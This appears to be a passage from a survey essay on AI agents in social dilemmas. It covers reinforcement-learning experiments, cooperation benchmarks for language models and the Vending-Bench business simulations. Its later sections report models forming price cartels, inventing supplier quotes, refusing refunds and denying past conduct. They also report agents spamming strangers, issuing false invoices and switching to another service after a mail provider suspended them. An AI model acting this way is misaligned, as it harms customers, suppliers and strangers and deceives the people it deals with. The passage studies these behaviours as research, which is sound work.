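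In Commons Harvest, seven agents share apple patches that never regrow once stripped. Benevolent agents that used estimated rewards earned 416 in total, nearly double the selfish group's 211, but their poorest member earned only about 9, compared with 28 in the selfish group. Benevolent agents that knew the true rewards earned 657, of which one agent took about 560. A control group whose rewards did not take the other agents into account earned 302, and its poorest member earned 31, so a good outcome for the poorest agent in this game is not evidence of a social preference.

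Agents in Commons Harvest can also fire a beam that reduces the target's reward by 50. Inequity-averse agents with access to the true rewards had a reason to fire at anyone ahead of them, and their group ended with a reward of about −1,900. Fehr and Schmidt's formula penalises falling behind as well as getting ahead, so the same preference that makes an agent share work in one game can lead agents to attack each other in another.

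In a third game, Escape Room, three of five agents must each lose 1 to hold a lever while the other two leave through a door and collect 10 each, for a group total of 17. In every group that succeeded without a further change, the same agents held the lever in every episode. Those agents would have been better off in a selfish group, where nobody holds the lever and everyone gets 0.

Mohamed and colleagues then gave each agent a ledger of everyone's estimated earnings over past episodes, and used it to reduce the reward of agents that had been ahead. With the ledger, the group earned about 13, and even the poorest agent gained 1.3 on average. The lost 4 points came from poor coordination. Each agent pulled at the first step about 35% of the time, and independent choices at that rate produce exactly three pullers in only 18% of attempts, which matches the observed result.

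During training, the method still requires each agent to receive everything the others observe and do. When agents could see only the area around them, benevolence still worked, but inequity aversion failed because the look-ahead evaluated positions incorrectly from partial views. The method also assumes that agents value the same things. Mohamed and colleagues relaxed this assumption by making apples worth twice as much to two of the five agents in Clean Up. Using estimated rewards still produced more equal returns than using true rewards, but no agent learned to give more apples to those that valued them more.

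All the agents in a group had the same kind of reward, so these experiments test only the claim that moral constraints can leave the group as a whole better off. An agent that ate apples and never cleaned would presumably do very well among five willing cleaners.

### Fine-tuning language models

The agents described so far began with no knowledge of the world. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, can already interpret a description of a game to some extent. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task, might therefore teach it a principle that it can apply in other situations.

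*Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) trained Gemma 2, a small open model with about two billion parameters, with moral rewards. A prompt showed the payoffs of a repeated prisoner's dilemma (4, 3, 1 and 0) and both players' last moves. It labelled the actions "action1" and "action2" and left out the game's name, so that the model could not just repeat text about prisoner's dilemmas from its earlier training. The model played against tit for tat or against another model that was also being trained.

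The main experiments compared four rewards: the model's own payoff, the players' combined payoff (the utilitarian reward), the rule against defecting on a cooperator, and a mix of the model's own payoff and that rule. All four included a penalty for answers that were not valid moves. The model learned strategies that fitted the moral rewards. Moral training could also change a model that had first learned to play selfishly, which matters because developers often start from a model that already has unwanted behavior.

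Some of the moral strategies carried over to several other games, all of them small and defined by a table of payoffs. This is modest evidence that the model learned something more general than a response to a single table, but it doesn't show that the model would keep an agreement while negotiating by email.

Another doubt is that, even when the reward penalised the highest-scoring action, the prompt asked the model which action it would take to get the highest possible score. A model trained this way may have learned to cooperate or to ignore instructions worded that way, and we cannot tell which from its moves alone.

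Lu and colleagues trained models with examples instead of rewards. They derived the choices that a selfish person and a person with the preferences Alger and Weibull describe would make, and fine-tuned models on small sets of these choices. The models' behaviour became more like that of the type they were trained on. They also tested the models on dilemmas about self-driving cars and on setting prices, which are less like the training games than another payoff table would be.

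*MoralReason* (2025) trained models on written moral scenarios, with rewards based on both their decisions and whether their reasoning fitted a chosen ethical theory. The trained models followed the theory more closely in scenarios they had not seen, though these involved the same kind of task. A model that applies a theory well in written scenarios can still act differently when its own payoff is at stake, so this result complements the game experiments but does not replace them.

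### What a moral reward leaves out

Someone has to choose which moral theory the reward encodes. Tennant and colleagues argue that an explicit formula can at least be inspected. Developers more often train models on human ratings of the models' answers, which leaves the values implicit and dependent on who the raters are. This is a fair point in favour of formulas, but the formulas above differ on whether mutual defection is acceptable and how to treat a cheat, and a reader who accepts one may reject another. Each also covers only the agents in the game and, like a cartel's agreement, gives no weight to outsiders.

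A large enough payoff can also outweigh a moral reward. Suppose an agent's reward combines its payoff in the game with a penalty of 5 for defecting on a partner who has just cooperated. In the standard game, if the partner cooperates again, the agent earns 3 by cooperating and 5 − 5 = 0 by defecting. If one unusually large deal raises the payoff for defecting to 50, the agent earns 45 by defecting, and so it defects. Like a day-care centre's fine for late pickup, the penalty deters only when it exceeds the benefit of breaking the rule, so the designer has to know the largest possible gain from defecting in advance to set it high enough.

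Mohamed and colleagues found that in Commons Harvest, the beam's large 50-point penalty dominated what the agents' reward models learned and made the models' estimates of everything else less accurate.

An agent trained on the pure rule avoids this trade-off because it has no payoff to weigh against the penalty. But for the same reason, the rule-followers chose partners who exploited them. An agent has to care somewhat about its own payoff to avoid bad partners, and if it cares at all, it has something to gain by breaking the rule.

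Changing the reward can also hide an agent's losses. In the mixed populations, the rule-followers often scored highly on their moral reward while earning the lowest payoffs in the game. A designer who checked only the moral reward would conclude that they were doing well. Designers need to measure the original payoffs to find out whether a constraint benefits the agent that follows it, or the person the agent works for.

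## How language-model agents behave in social dilemmas

Released language models are trained on human text and then trained further to act as their developers want. Users can't easily predict whether such a model will behave selfishly when it makes choices on their behalf. Researchers test this by describing a social dilemma in a prompt and recording what the model does. Defection is evidence about a model's default behaviour only when the prompt states no goal, because a model told to maximise its own points is following an instruction when it defects.

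### A shared fishery

In GovSim, a simulation published by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues in 2024, groups of language-model agents managed a common resource such as the fish in a lake. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that smaller models consistently used up the resource despite good intentions. Piatti and colleagues found that the resource lasted longer when the prompt asked agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

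Such a prompt could help because a fisher who considers only her own catch may not notice that the stock would shrink if everyone took as much as she does. Suppose five fishers share a lake with 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever they leave doubles by the next month, up to a limit of 100. If each takes 10 tonnes, 50 remain and the stock recovers fully. If each takes 15, only 25 remain, and next month there are 50 tonnes, not enough for everyone to take 15 again.

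The prompt resembles Roemer's rule, but it also gives the agent useful information by working out the effect of overfishing. A selfish agent that hadn't worked this out for itself might also fish less once it knew. The finding therefore doesn't show that a moral motive saved the fish, and it comes from models that are now old.

### Reasoning models and free riding

In early 2025, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Seven copies of the same model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each had 20 tokens a round to keep or contribute, and contributions grew by 60% before the group shared them equally. The agents could choose between a group with sanctions and one without, as in Gürerk's experiment with people. A reward cost the giver 1 token and gave the recipient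 1, while a punishment cost 1 and took away 3. The prompt stated no goal, and the agents could not talk to each other.

Before any sanctions, each agent would get 40 tokens a round if nobody contributed and 52 if everyone contributed everything. In the table, free riding means contributing 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Reasoning model? | Average contribution | Free riding | Average payoff per round |
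|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | No | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | Yes | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Yes | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | Yes | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | Yes | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | Yes | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

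The ordinary models contributed more than the reasoning models and earned more, averaging about 45.5 tokens a round compared with 41.1. This supports the claim that moral constraints can leave societies better off, but the two groups' payoffs overlap. GPT-4o-mini, an ordinary model, contributed more than any reasoning model and earned less than three of them.

Punishment seems to explain this. An average contribution of *c* tokens should bring each agent 40 + 0.6*c* tokens before sanctions. For GPT-4o-mini that is 48.9, which is 7.5 more than it earned. Rewards only move tokens between agents, but each punishment destroys 4 tokens. On high effort, o3-mini contributed a fair amount and still earned less than it would have if nobody had contributed or punished. The figures for that version and for o1-preview come from a single run each.

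*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, Qwen3-30B and the older GPT-4o in four one-shot dilemmas. The newer models nearly always defected, with or without reasoning, so the study does not clearly confirm that reasoning makes models selfish. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it usually free-rode. The prompts told every model to maximise its own points, so the results do not show how these models behave by default.

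### What moral framing changes

Describing a dilemma in moral terms makes models more cooperative, but not reliably. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) compares neutral descriptions of the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game with three moral versions. In one, two rival developers each decide whether to train on data that violates users' privacy. Each gets 50 of the month's 100 new users if both respect privacy, and 30 if both violate it. If only one violates it, that one gets 75 and the other 25. The other two versions involve business partners who have agreed to report their earnings truthfully and manufacturers who can make a household cleaner safe for the environment.

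The prompts stated no goal, and the opponent either always cooperated or always defected. The table gives results for six of the nine models, averaged over both games. In the public goods game, a partial contribution counts as partial cooperation.

| Model | Cooperation, neutral version | Cooperation, moral versions | Relative payoff, moral versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 76% | 24% |
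| GPT-4o | 20% | 68% | 32% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34% | 56% | 43% |
| o3-mini | 20% | 47% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% | 15% | 84% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 8% | 92% |

All nine models cooperated more in the moral versions. The last three in the table are reasoning models, but o3-mini cooperated as often as GPT-4o in the neutral version, so again, whether a model is a reasoning model doesn't reliably predict whether it is selfish or cooperative.

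The relative payoffs make moral behavior look disadvantageous, largely because of how Backmann and colleagues defined them. In each round, an agent scores 0% if it got the lowest payoff available given its opponent's move, and 100% if it got the highest. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, defecting always earns more against a given move, so two agents that cooperate throughout would both score 0% despite earning 3 points each per round, while two that always defect would both score 100% despite earning 1. The measure therefore shows what each agent gave up by not defecting, but not what the pair gained by cooperating.

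In some games, an agent was eliminated if its payoff fell below a threshold. When at risk of elimination, GPT-4o stayed above the threshold in every round of the neutral version but in only 54% of rounds in the moral versions. All the models cooperated less when they could be eliminated.

Most models cooperated most when they had promised a business partner that they would report earnings truthfully, and least when users' privacy was at stake. The difference might arise because the models give little weight to outsiders, or because the agents were partners in the first case and competitors in the second.

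### Contributing whatever the risk

A model may cooperate without responding to the stakes. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game in which six players each start with 40 units and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group contributes at least 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, a disaster destroys all their savings with probability *p*.

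If nobody contributes, each player can expect 40(1 − *p*) units, which is 36 when the risk *p* is 10% and 4 when it is 90%. If each contributes a fair share of 20, each keeps 20. The group therefore does best by contributing nothing when *p* is below 1/2 and exactly 120 units in total when *p* is above 1/2.

Six copies of the same model played at 11 levels of risk, from 0 to 100%, with no goal stated in the prompt.

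| Model | Contribution per player at zero risk | Games reaching the target, all risks | Expected payoff per player, all risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |

Four of the five models contributed even when there was no risk. Contributing then leaves the contributor worse off and helps nobody, so neither caution nor kindness can explain it. GPT-5.6 Luna treated the zero-risk case differently but contributed about as much at a risk of 10% as at 90%. Only Grok's contributions were far from the fair share, and they were well above it.

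Over these 11 levels of risk, a group that never contributed would average 20 units per member. Gemini's groups earned the same average, and the other models' groups earned less. The best possible play would have averaged 25.5. Cooperation left groups better off when the risk of disaster was high. At 90% risk, a Gemini group kept 20 units per member, compared with an expected 4 if it had contributed nothing. But at 10% risk, it lost as much as it had gained at 90%, because it prevented an unlikely disaster and kept 20 units per member instead of an expected 36.

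The original prompt named the type of game and said that the group "must" reach the target, so the models might have been repeating what they had read about such games. But most models still contributed at zero risk when the prompt used neutral wording and didn't name the game. They could have recognised the game from its rules, so this doesn't entirely rule out an effect of training data.

Telling the models that only their own cash mattered had a larger effect. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna then contributed almost nothing at zero risk. But Claude and Gemini still contributed about 20 units each at a risk of 10%. Only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from a low contribution at 10% (7.7) to the fair share at 90% (20.1). A very cautious player might prefer to keep 20 units for certain even at a low risk, so Claude's and Gemini's contributions at 10% are weaker evidence of a fixed habit than contributions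 at zero risk.

When answering separate questions based on the original prompt, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna usually identified the strategy with the higher average payoff but did not change their contributions, so models that can identify the selfish choice do not necessarily make it.

### Cooperating with partners who don't

An agent that keeps cooperating with people who exploit it harms its owner. Huynh and colleagues also placed each model with five scripted players who never contributed. One player can't reach the target alone, so everything the model contributed was wasted, though a few early contributions might be worth making to learn how the others will behave. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna contributed between 8 and 14 units and stopped almost completely once the target became impossible to reach. Qwen and Grok each contributed about 30 of their 40 units, more than 11 of them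 after that point.

Sticking to an exact fair share can also fail in mixed groups. All-Gemini groups always reached the target, but when one Qwen player replaced a Gemini player, they reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, leaving the group just short. A Claude group could still reach the target after the same replacement because Claude contributed slightly more than its share.

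In the 2025 moral-framing experiments, the opponent's behaviour was the strongest predictor of how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated. For GPT-4o, the type of game and the business-partner scenario mattered more. So although GPT-4o cooperated more often overall, it isn't necessarily the better agent for a deal with someone who might cheat.

### The effect of numbers and wording

Multiplying all the payoffs in a game by the same amount should not affect a self-interested maximiser, because it doesn't change which choice has the higher payoff. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 10,000 ten-round games, with each model playing a copy of itself. The payoffs were penalties instead of rewards, set at ten scales from 0.01 to 1,000 times the original amounts.

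| Model | Lowest cooperation rate at any scale | Highest cooperation rate at any scale |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

As the penalties grew, the models changed their behavior in different directions. Grok defected most often when the penalties were tiny, while Qwen became slightly less cooperative as they increased. Anyone who tested Grok at only one scale could have concluded that it was mostly selfish or almost always cooperative, depending on the scale.

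Within each model, the effect of scale also varied by a factor of about two between languages. But the Arabic and Chinese prompts told models to maximise a reward while listing the payoffs as penalties, so the language itself may not have caused the difference.

Telling agents that they were cooperative sometimes made them cooperate less. The prompt described each agent as either cooperative or selfish. Except when the penalties were tiny, Claude and Gemini cooperated about 20 percentage points more when told they were cooperative than when told they were selfish, but Qwen cooperated 68 points less. The experiment doesn't establish why. The story was a criminal interrogation, so Qwen may have interpreted "cooperative" as cooperating with the police, which would mean defecting against the other suspect.

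Other changes of wording matter much less. When Backmann and colleagues paraphrased two of their prompts, the cooperation rates of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 changed by an average of 1.8 percentage points. But this doesn't show that the models would behave similarly with different amounts of money or in a different story.

Familiarity with famous games may also affect the results. In the *CoopEval* experiments, models did best in the prisoner's dilemma. Tewolde and colleagues suspect this is because the game is simple or appears often in training text. Good results in that game may therefore overstate how well a model would handle an unfamiliar negotiation with the same incentives.

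### Large groups and imitation

Many people may soon have AI assistants that compete for the same resources, and may copy whichever assistants seem to do best. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated this with Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. They asked each model to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into computer code, so that simulating groups of up to 256 agents took little compute. Half the prompts asked for a strategy that served the group and half for a selfish one, so the experiment tests how models carry out these instructions rather than how they behave without them.

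In the simulation of imitation, 512 users each began with one model and one type of instruction. They played in groups of 4 or 64 and tended to copy users who had earned more. The table shows the results after about 2,000 rounds of copying. Welfare is 0% at the lowest total the group could earn and 100% at the highest.

| | Public goods game | Collective-risk game | Shared resource |
|---|---|---|---|
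| Welfare, groups of 4 | 65% | 57% | 91% |
| Welfare, groups of 64 | 4% | 23% | 15% |
| Users with group-serving strategies, groups of 4 | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| Users with group-serving strategies, groups of 64 | 11% | 9% | 19% |

Selfish strategies took over in groups of 64, and almost everyone was worse off than they could have been. Even the 23% score in the collective-risk game was no better than the score of about 24% that a group would get if everyone always defected.

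Free riding is more tempting in larger groups. In this public goods game, each contribution doubles before the group shares it, so a contributor gets back half of what she gives in a group of 4 but only about 3% in a group of 64. Small groups are also more likely to bring together users with similar strategies by chance. If half the users have group-serving strategies, about 1 in 16 groups of four will consist entirely of such users, but practically no groups of 64 will. The members of these uniformly group-serving groups will do well enough for others to copy them.

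A larger population can have the opposite effect from a larger group. When Huynh and colleagues simulated imitation among only six agents, all in one group, the model that contributed the least became more common. Suppose the risk is 90%, five players contribute 20 units each, and the sixth contributes 18. The group misses its target, so the sixth player expects to keep 2.2 units instead of 20. But the others expect to keep only 2, so they still tend to copy the sixth player. In a population of 30, where agents met in many different groups of six, Gemini's strategy of contributing exactly its fair share spread instead at moderate and high risk.

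Willis and colleagues' agents couldn't communicate, build reputations or make agreements, and the results depended on how strongly users favoured higher earners. The simulations show what could go wrong in large anonymous systems, but they don't predict that it will.

### Contracts, mediators and reputation

*CoopEval* tested whether agents told to be selfish would cooperate under different rules. In the repeated games, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. In the reputation games, agents changed partners every round and saw either their partner's recent moves or a longer record that included the moves of earlier partners. Under the other two sets of rules, agents proposed contracts or mediators, voted on them, and then decided whether to accept the winning proposal.

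A contract for the standard prisoner's dilemma could require anyone who defects against a cooperator to give the cooperator 3 points. The defector then ends up with 2 points instead of 5, and the cooperator with 3 instead of 0, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does. A mediator could promise to cooperate for both players if both delegate their choice to it, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. Neither player then loses by delegating, even if the other refuses. This gives the same protection as the program MATCH, but players don't have to read each other's code.

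In the table, 0% is what agents earn if everyone defects, and 100% is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

| Arrangement | All models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, longer record | 23% | – |
| Reputation, partner's own moves | 32% | – |
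| Repeated game with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

When these agents could make enforceable contracts, they gained most of the benefits of cooperation without any moral instruction. Selection also helped, because models that handled the contracts badly earned less and became rare. The rules agents compete under therefore strongly affect whether competition destroys or strengthens cooperation.

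Reputation worked much less well, although in theory it can also sustain full cooperation when agents have long enough records. Models cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record. They punished defectors by defecting against them 80–100% of the time, but an agent gained little by proving it was cooperative. Gauthier's argument depends on partners rewarding visible restraint, which these models mostly did not do.

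The gains from contracts were also unequal. Before selection, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114% of the payoff from full cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 56%, partly because Claude was sometimes too generous towards models that defected. Tewolde and colleagues warn that the same arrangements could support collusion. Two sellers' agents could use the contract described above to enforce a high price, and it would then compensate a seller whose rival had offered customers a better deal.

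## What happens when AI agents are told only to maximise profit

Restraint can save a fishery, but sellers who refrain from competing with one another form a cartel, and their customers pay higher prices. Cooperation only requires that the participants help one another, and whether it is moral depends partly on how it affects everyone else.

Suppose two people own vending machines that stand side by side and sell the same bottled water, which costs the owners $1 a bottle. At a price of *p* dollars, passers-by buy 160 − 40*p* bottles a day, all from the cheaper machine, or half from each if the prices match. After a price war, both owners charge $1.50, sell 100 bottles a day between them and make a daily profit of $25 each. If they agree to charge $2.50, they sell 60 bottles and make $45 each. Either owner could then drop to $2.49 and make about $90 while the other made nothing, so the owners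 face a prisoner's dilemma in which keeping the price up is the cooperative choice.

The agreement brings the owners an extra $40 a day and costs their customers $80. Customers who still buy pay $60 more in total. The other $20 comes from the 40 bottles that no longer sell, each worth on average 50 cents more than the old price to the person who would have bought it. An owner who refuses to undercut her partner when she would profit by it is following a rule against her own interest, just as an honest seller does. A rule against price-fixing costs both owners money, but their customers gain more than the owners lose.

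### Pricing software that colludes without communicating

In a 2020 study, the economist Emilio Calvano and three co-authors had simple Q-learning programs repeatedly set prices in a simulated market, with profit as the only reward. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to collude, but they learned to charge well above the competitive price. They typically earned 70–90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made.

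When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then raised their prices back up over several rounds. This pattern of punishment followed by forgiveness resembles the strategies that do well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The programs took hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn it, which may partly explain why the selfish learners in Tennant and colleagues' experiments were still defecting after 10,000 rounds.

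Language models need no such training. In 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had agents based on GPT-4 set prices in a similar market. They instructed the agents to seek long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The agents quickly settled on prices above the competitive level. When the prompt included a reminder that lower prices usually sell more units, the agents charged less, but still more than the competitive level. In their written reasoning, they often referred to avoiding price wars.

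In both experiments, the sellers colluded without an agreement, which is hard to prosecute under laws aimed at people who conspire. Agents that can email each other can collude more directly.

### A year in charge of a vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, created the benchmark *Vending-Bench 2*, in which a language model manages a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year. The model starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It searches the internet for suppliers, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and answers complaints. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week. Some suppliers try to cheat the model, and others deliver late or go out of business. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

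The prompt tells the model that only its bank balance at the end of the year counts, and that it should "do whatever it takes" to maximise it. The score does not depend on how the model made the money. Andon Labs usually averages five runs for each model.

In the Arena, the multi-agent version, several models each run a machine at the same location. They can email, pay and trade with each other, but each has its own score. Customers nearly always choose the cheapest products, so price wars are common. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, the agents know that their rivals are AIs but not which models they are. Recent comparisons use only four to six games each.

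### Honest and dishonest sellers

Early in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel in the Arena that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that it also steered competitors towards expensive suppliers and, months later, denied having done so.

In April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 earned more in the Arena than Opus 4.7, the next Claude model. Andon Labs reported that Opus 4.7 invented quotes from other suppliers to get lower prices, and paid none of the hundreds of refunds that customers requested for faulty goods. GPT-5.5 quoted real prices to suppliers and refunded every customer who complained, but it also joined price cartels and so sometimes overcharged customers.

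A month later, Opus 4.8's results seemed to show that good behaviour reduced profits. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model formed fewer cartels than earlier Claude models and showed none of their lying or power-seeking. But it earned much less than Opus 4.7 when playing alone and lost to both Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in the Arena.

Most of its mistakes were unrelated to honesty. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It often left its machine mostly empty, and it kept charging far more for Coke than its competitors did, even after sales stopped. It also rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run. When Andon Labs had the model reason less before acting, it earned much more, though still less than Opus 4.7.

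When Opus 4.8 held back, it also seemed to do so mostly to avoid consequences. In one case it considered whether another agent might report it for collusion, decided that the simulation allowed price coordination, and went ahead. In another it declined because collusion was risky and probably against the rules. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had turned down collusion on the grounds that integrity mattered more than short-term gains.

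In June, Claude Fable 5 behaved worse than Opus 4.8 and finished behind it. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, in which Fable 5 started every cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted some of its invitations, and GPT-5.5 accepted none, unlike in April. In separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten.

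Fable 5 could also identify the moral objection and then ignore it. It ruled out price-fixing as unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered proposing a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". But it refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids conduct that is easy to detect, regardless of how harmful it is.

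In the July games, Claude Opus 5 competed against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 invented supplier quotes and broke 11 truces with rivals, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi broke one. GPT-5.6 Sol still won, with about $7,400 according to TechFeed, against about $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi.

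A broken truce is ambiguous evidence of bad character. An agent that agrees to stop a price war and then cuts its price breaks its word to another seller, but its customers pay less. Agreeing to the truce may have been the greater wrong. Opus 5 joined or proposed cartels in all six of its games, and at one point recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against it.

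### The September results

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares three newer models in six solo runs each and four Arena games together. None of them colluded, but all three deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its old distributor had charged the reduced prices. In another run, it told a second supplier that it paid $1.00 for a soda when it was paying $1.35, and it got the lower price. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw.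 It was the first GPT model Andon Labs had caught lying to suppliers, and it won three of the four Arena games.

A model can therefore stop forming cartels but continue to lie. The victims also differ, since a cartel takes money from customers and an invented quote takes it from a supplier. Cheaper supplies could lower prices for customers, so a test that measured only customer prices might miss the dishonesty.

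### What dishonesty was worth

If moral constraint benefited individual agents in Vending-Bench, honest models should have earned more than similar dishonest ones. The table lists the average balance when playing alone for each model whose honesty towards suppliers Andon Labs has described.

| Model | Average final balance | Caught lying to suppliers? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | No |
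| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Below $7,343 | No |

The six models that lied averaged about $10,700 and the four that didn't averaged at most $10,000, but with so few models that isn't a meaningful difference. The top scorer, GPT-6 Astra, never lied, so lying isn't necessary for success. But it cost $810 a run in fees, compared with $104 for GPT-6 Sol, and probably won because it is the more capable model. A better test would run the same model with and without a rule against lying.

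Across the six July games, Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds and GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. If both models received similar numbers of valid complaints, Opus 5's misconduct in refusing refunds saved it roughly $108 a game compared with paying as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, or 1.5% of its final balance. It still finished about $400 behind GPT-5.6 Sol.

Lies to suppliers might have been worth more. If Opus 5.5 saved 35 cents a can on 3,000 cans, it would have gained $1,050, more than a tenth of its average balance. Lying accounts for at most that much on those cans, because the new supplier might have accepted $1.00 from a buyer who simply asked.

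The simulation also gives models little reason to be honest. According to TechRepublic, management answered every complaint with the same automated message and never intervened. In one game Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and had no clear penalty. The year also has a known end date, so a good reputation loses its value as the last day approaches. Gauthier's argument depends on partners who can recognise an honest agent and prefer to deal with it. Without such partners, an honest agent should in theory lose something by being honest, and the refund figures suggest that the loss here was small.

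Opus 4.8's low earnings are weak evidence that honesty reduces profit. An agent can refuse to lie without believing what others say, and Gauthier's constrained maximiser defects against anyone she expects to cheat her. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 was somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several settings where it acts as an agent, such as when someone hides malicious instructions in text it reads. The same training might have made the model both more honest and more gullible, but GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that honesty and gullibility need not go together.

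The lies also may not reflect how these models would treat real people. Honest people bluff in games where everyone has agreed to bluffing, and several of the models knew they were in a simulation. Fable 5 considered skipping refunds because the customers were only part of the simulation. However, the prompt did not describe deception as part of a game.

### Real customers and real money

Some agents have behaved just as badly outside simulations. For *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave seven leading models $300 and a computer each, and told them to make as much money as possible within 72 hours. The models sent 2,797 spam emails and billed strangers $12,431 for work nobody had ordered. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices.

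Qwen 3.8 was responsible for nearly all of the false billing. Etailment's *KI-Agenten* (2026) explains that the model sold a service for checking software. When it reached its email limit, it bought a subscription to another mailing service. After that service suspended its account, it began sending invoices through the payment company Stripe, issuing 50 for a total of $12,350. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 addresses of job seekers from an online forum and sent them advertising until one recipient complained publicly.

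None of the seven agents made any revenue. Together they spent about $2,800 on running the models and $360 on purchases. Misconduct also had consequences that were mostly absent from Vending-Bench. Mail services blocked accounts, and Bottleneck Labs stopped two of the models. But the better-behaved agents earned nothing either. GPT-5.6 spent $58 on advertising, attracted 48 visitors and received one $19 order, which the customer never paid for. The experiment shows that an instruction to make money can lead agents to harm strangers, but it can't show whether honest agents would have done better.

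Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* has the same limitation. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each started five real businesses, and all 15 lost money. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, the benchmark's rules forbade cold outreach and required easy refunds. OpenAI's businesses sold nothing but lost the least, an average of $89 each.

### Training models to win customers

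An instruction to maximise profit affects a model only while it is in the prompt. Competition could have a more lasting effect if companies train their models on whatever wins customers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The title refers to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about competition that drives everyone to sacrifice something they value.

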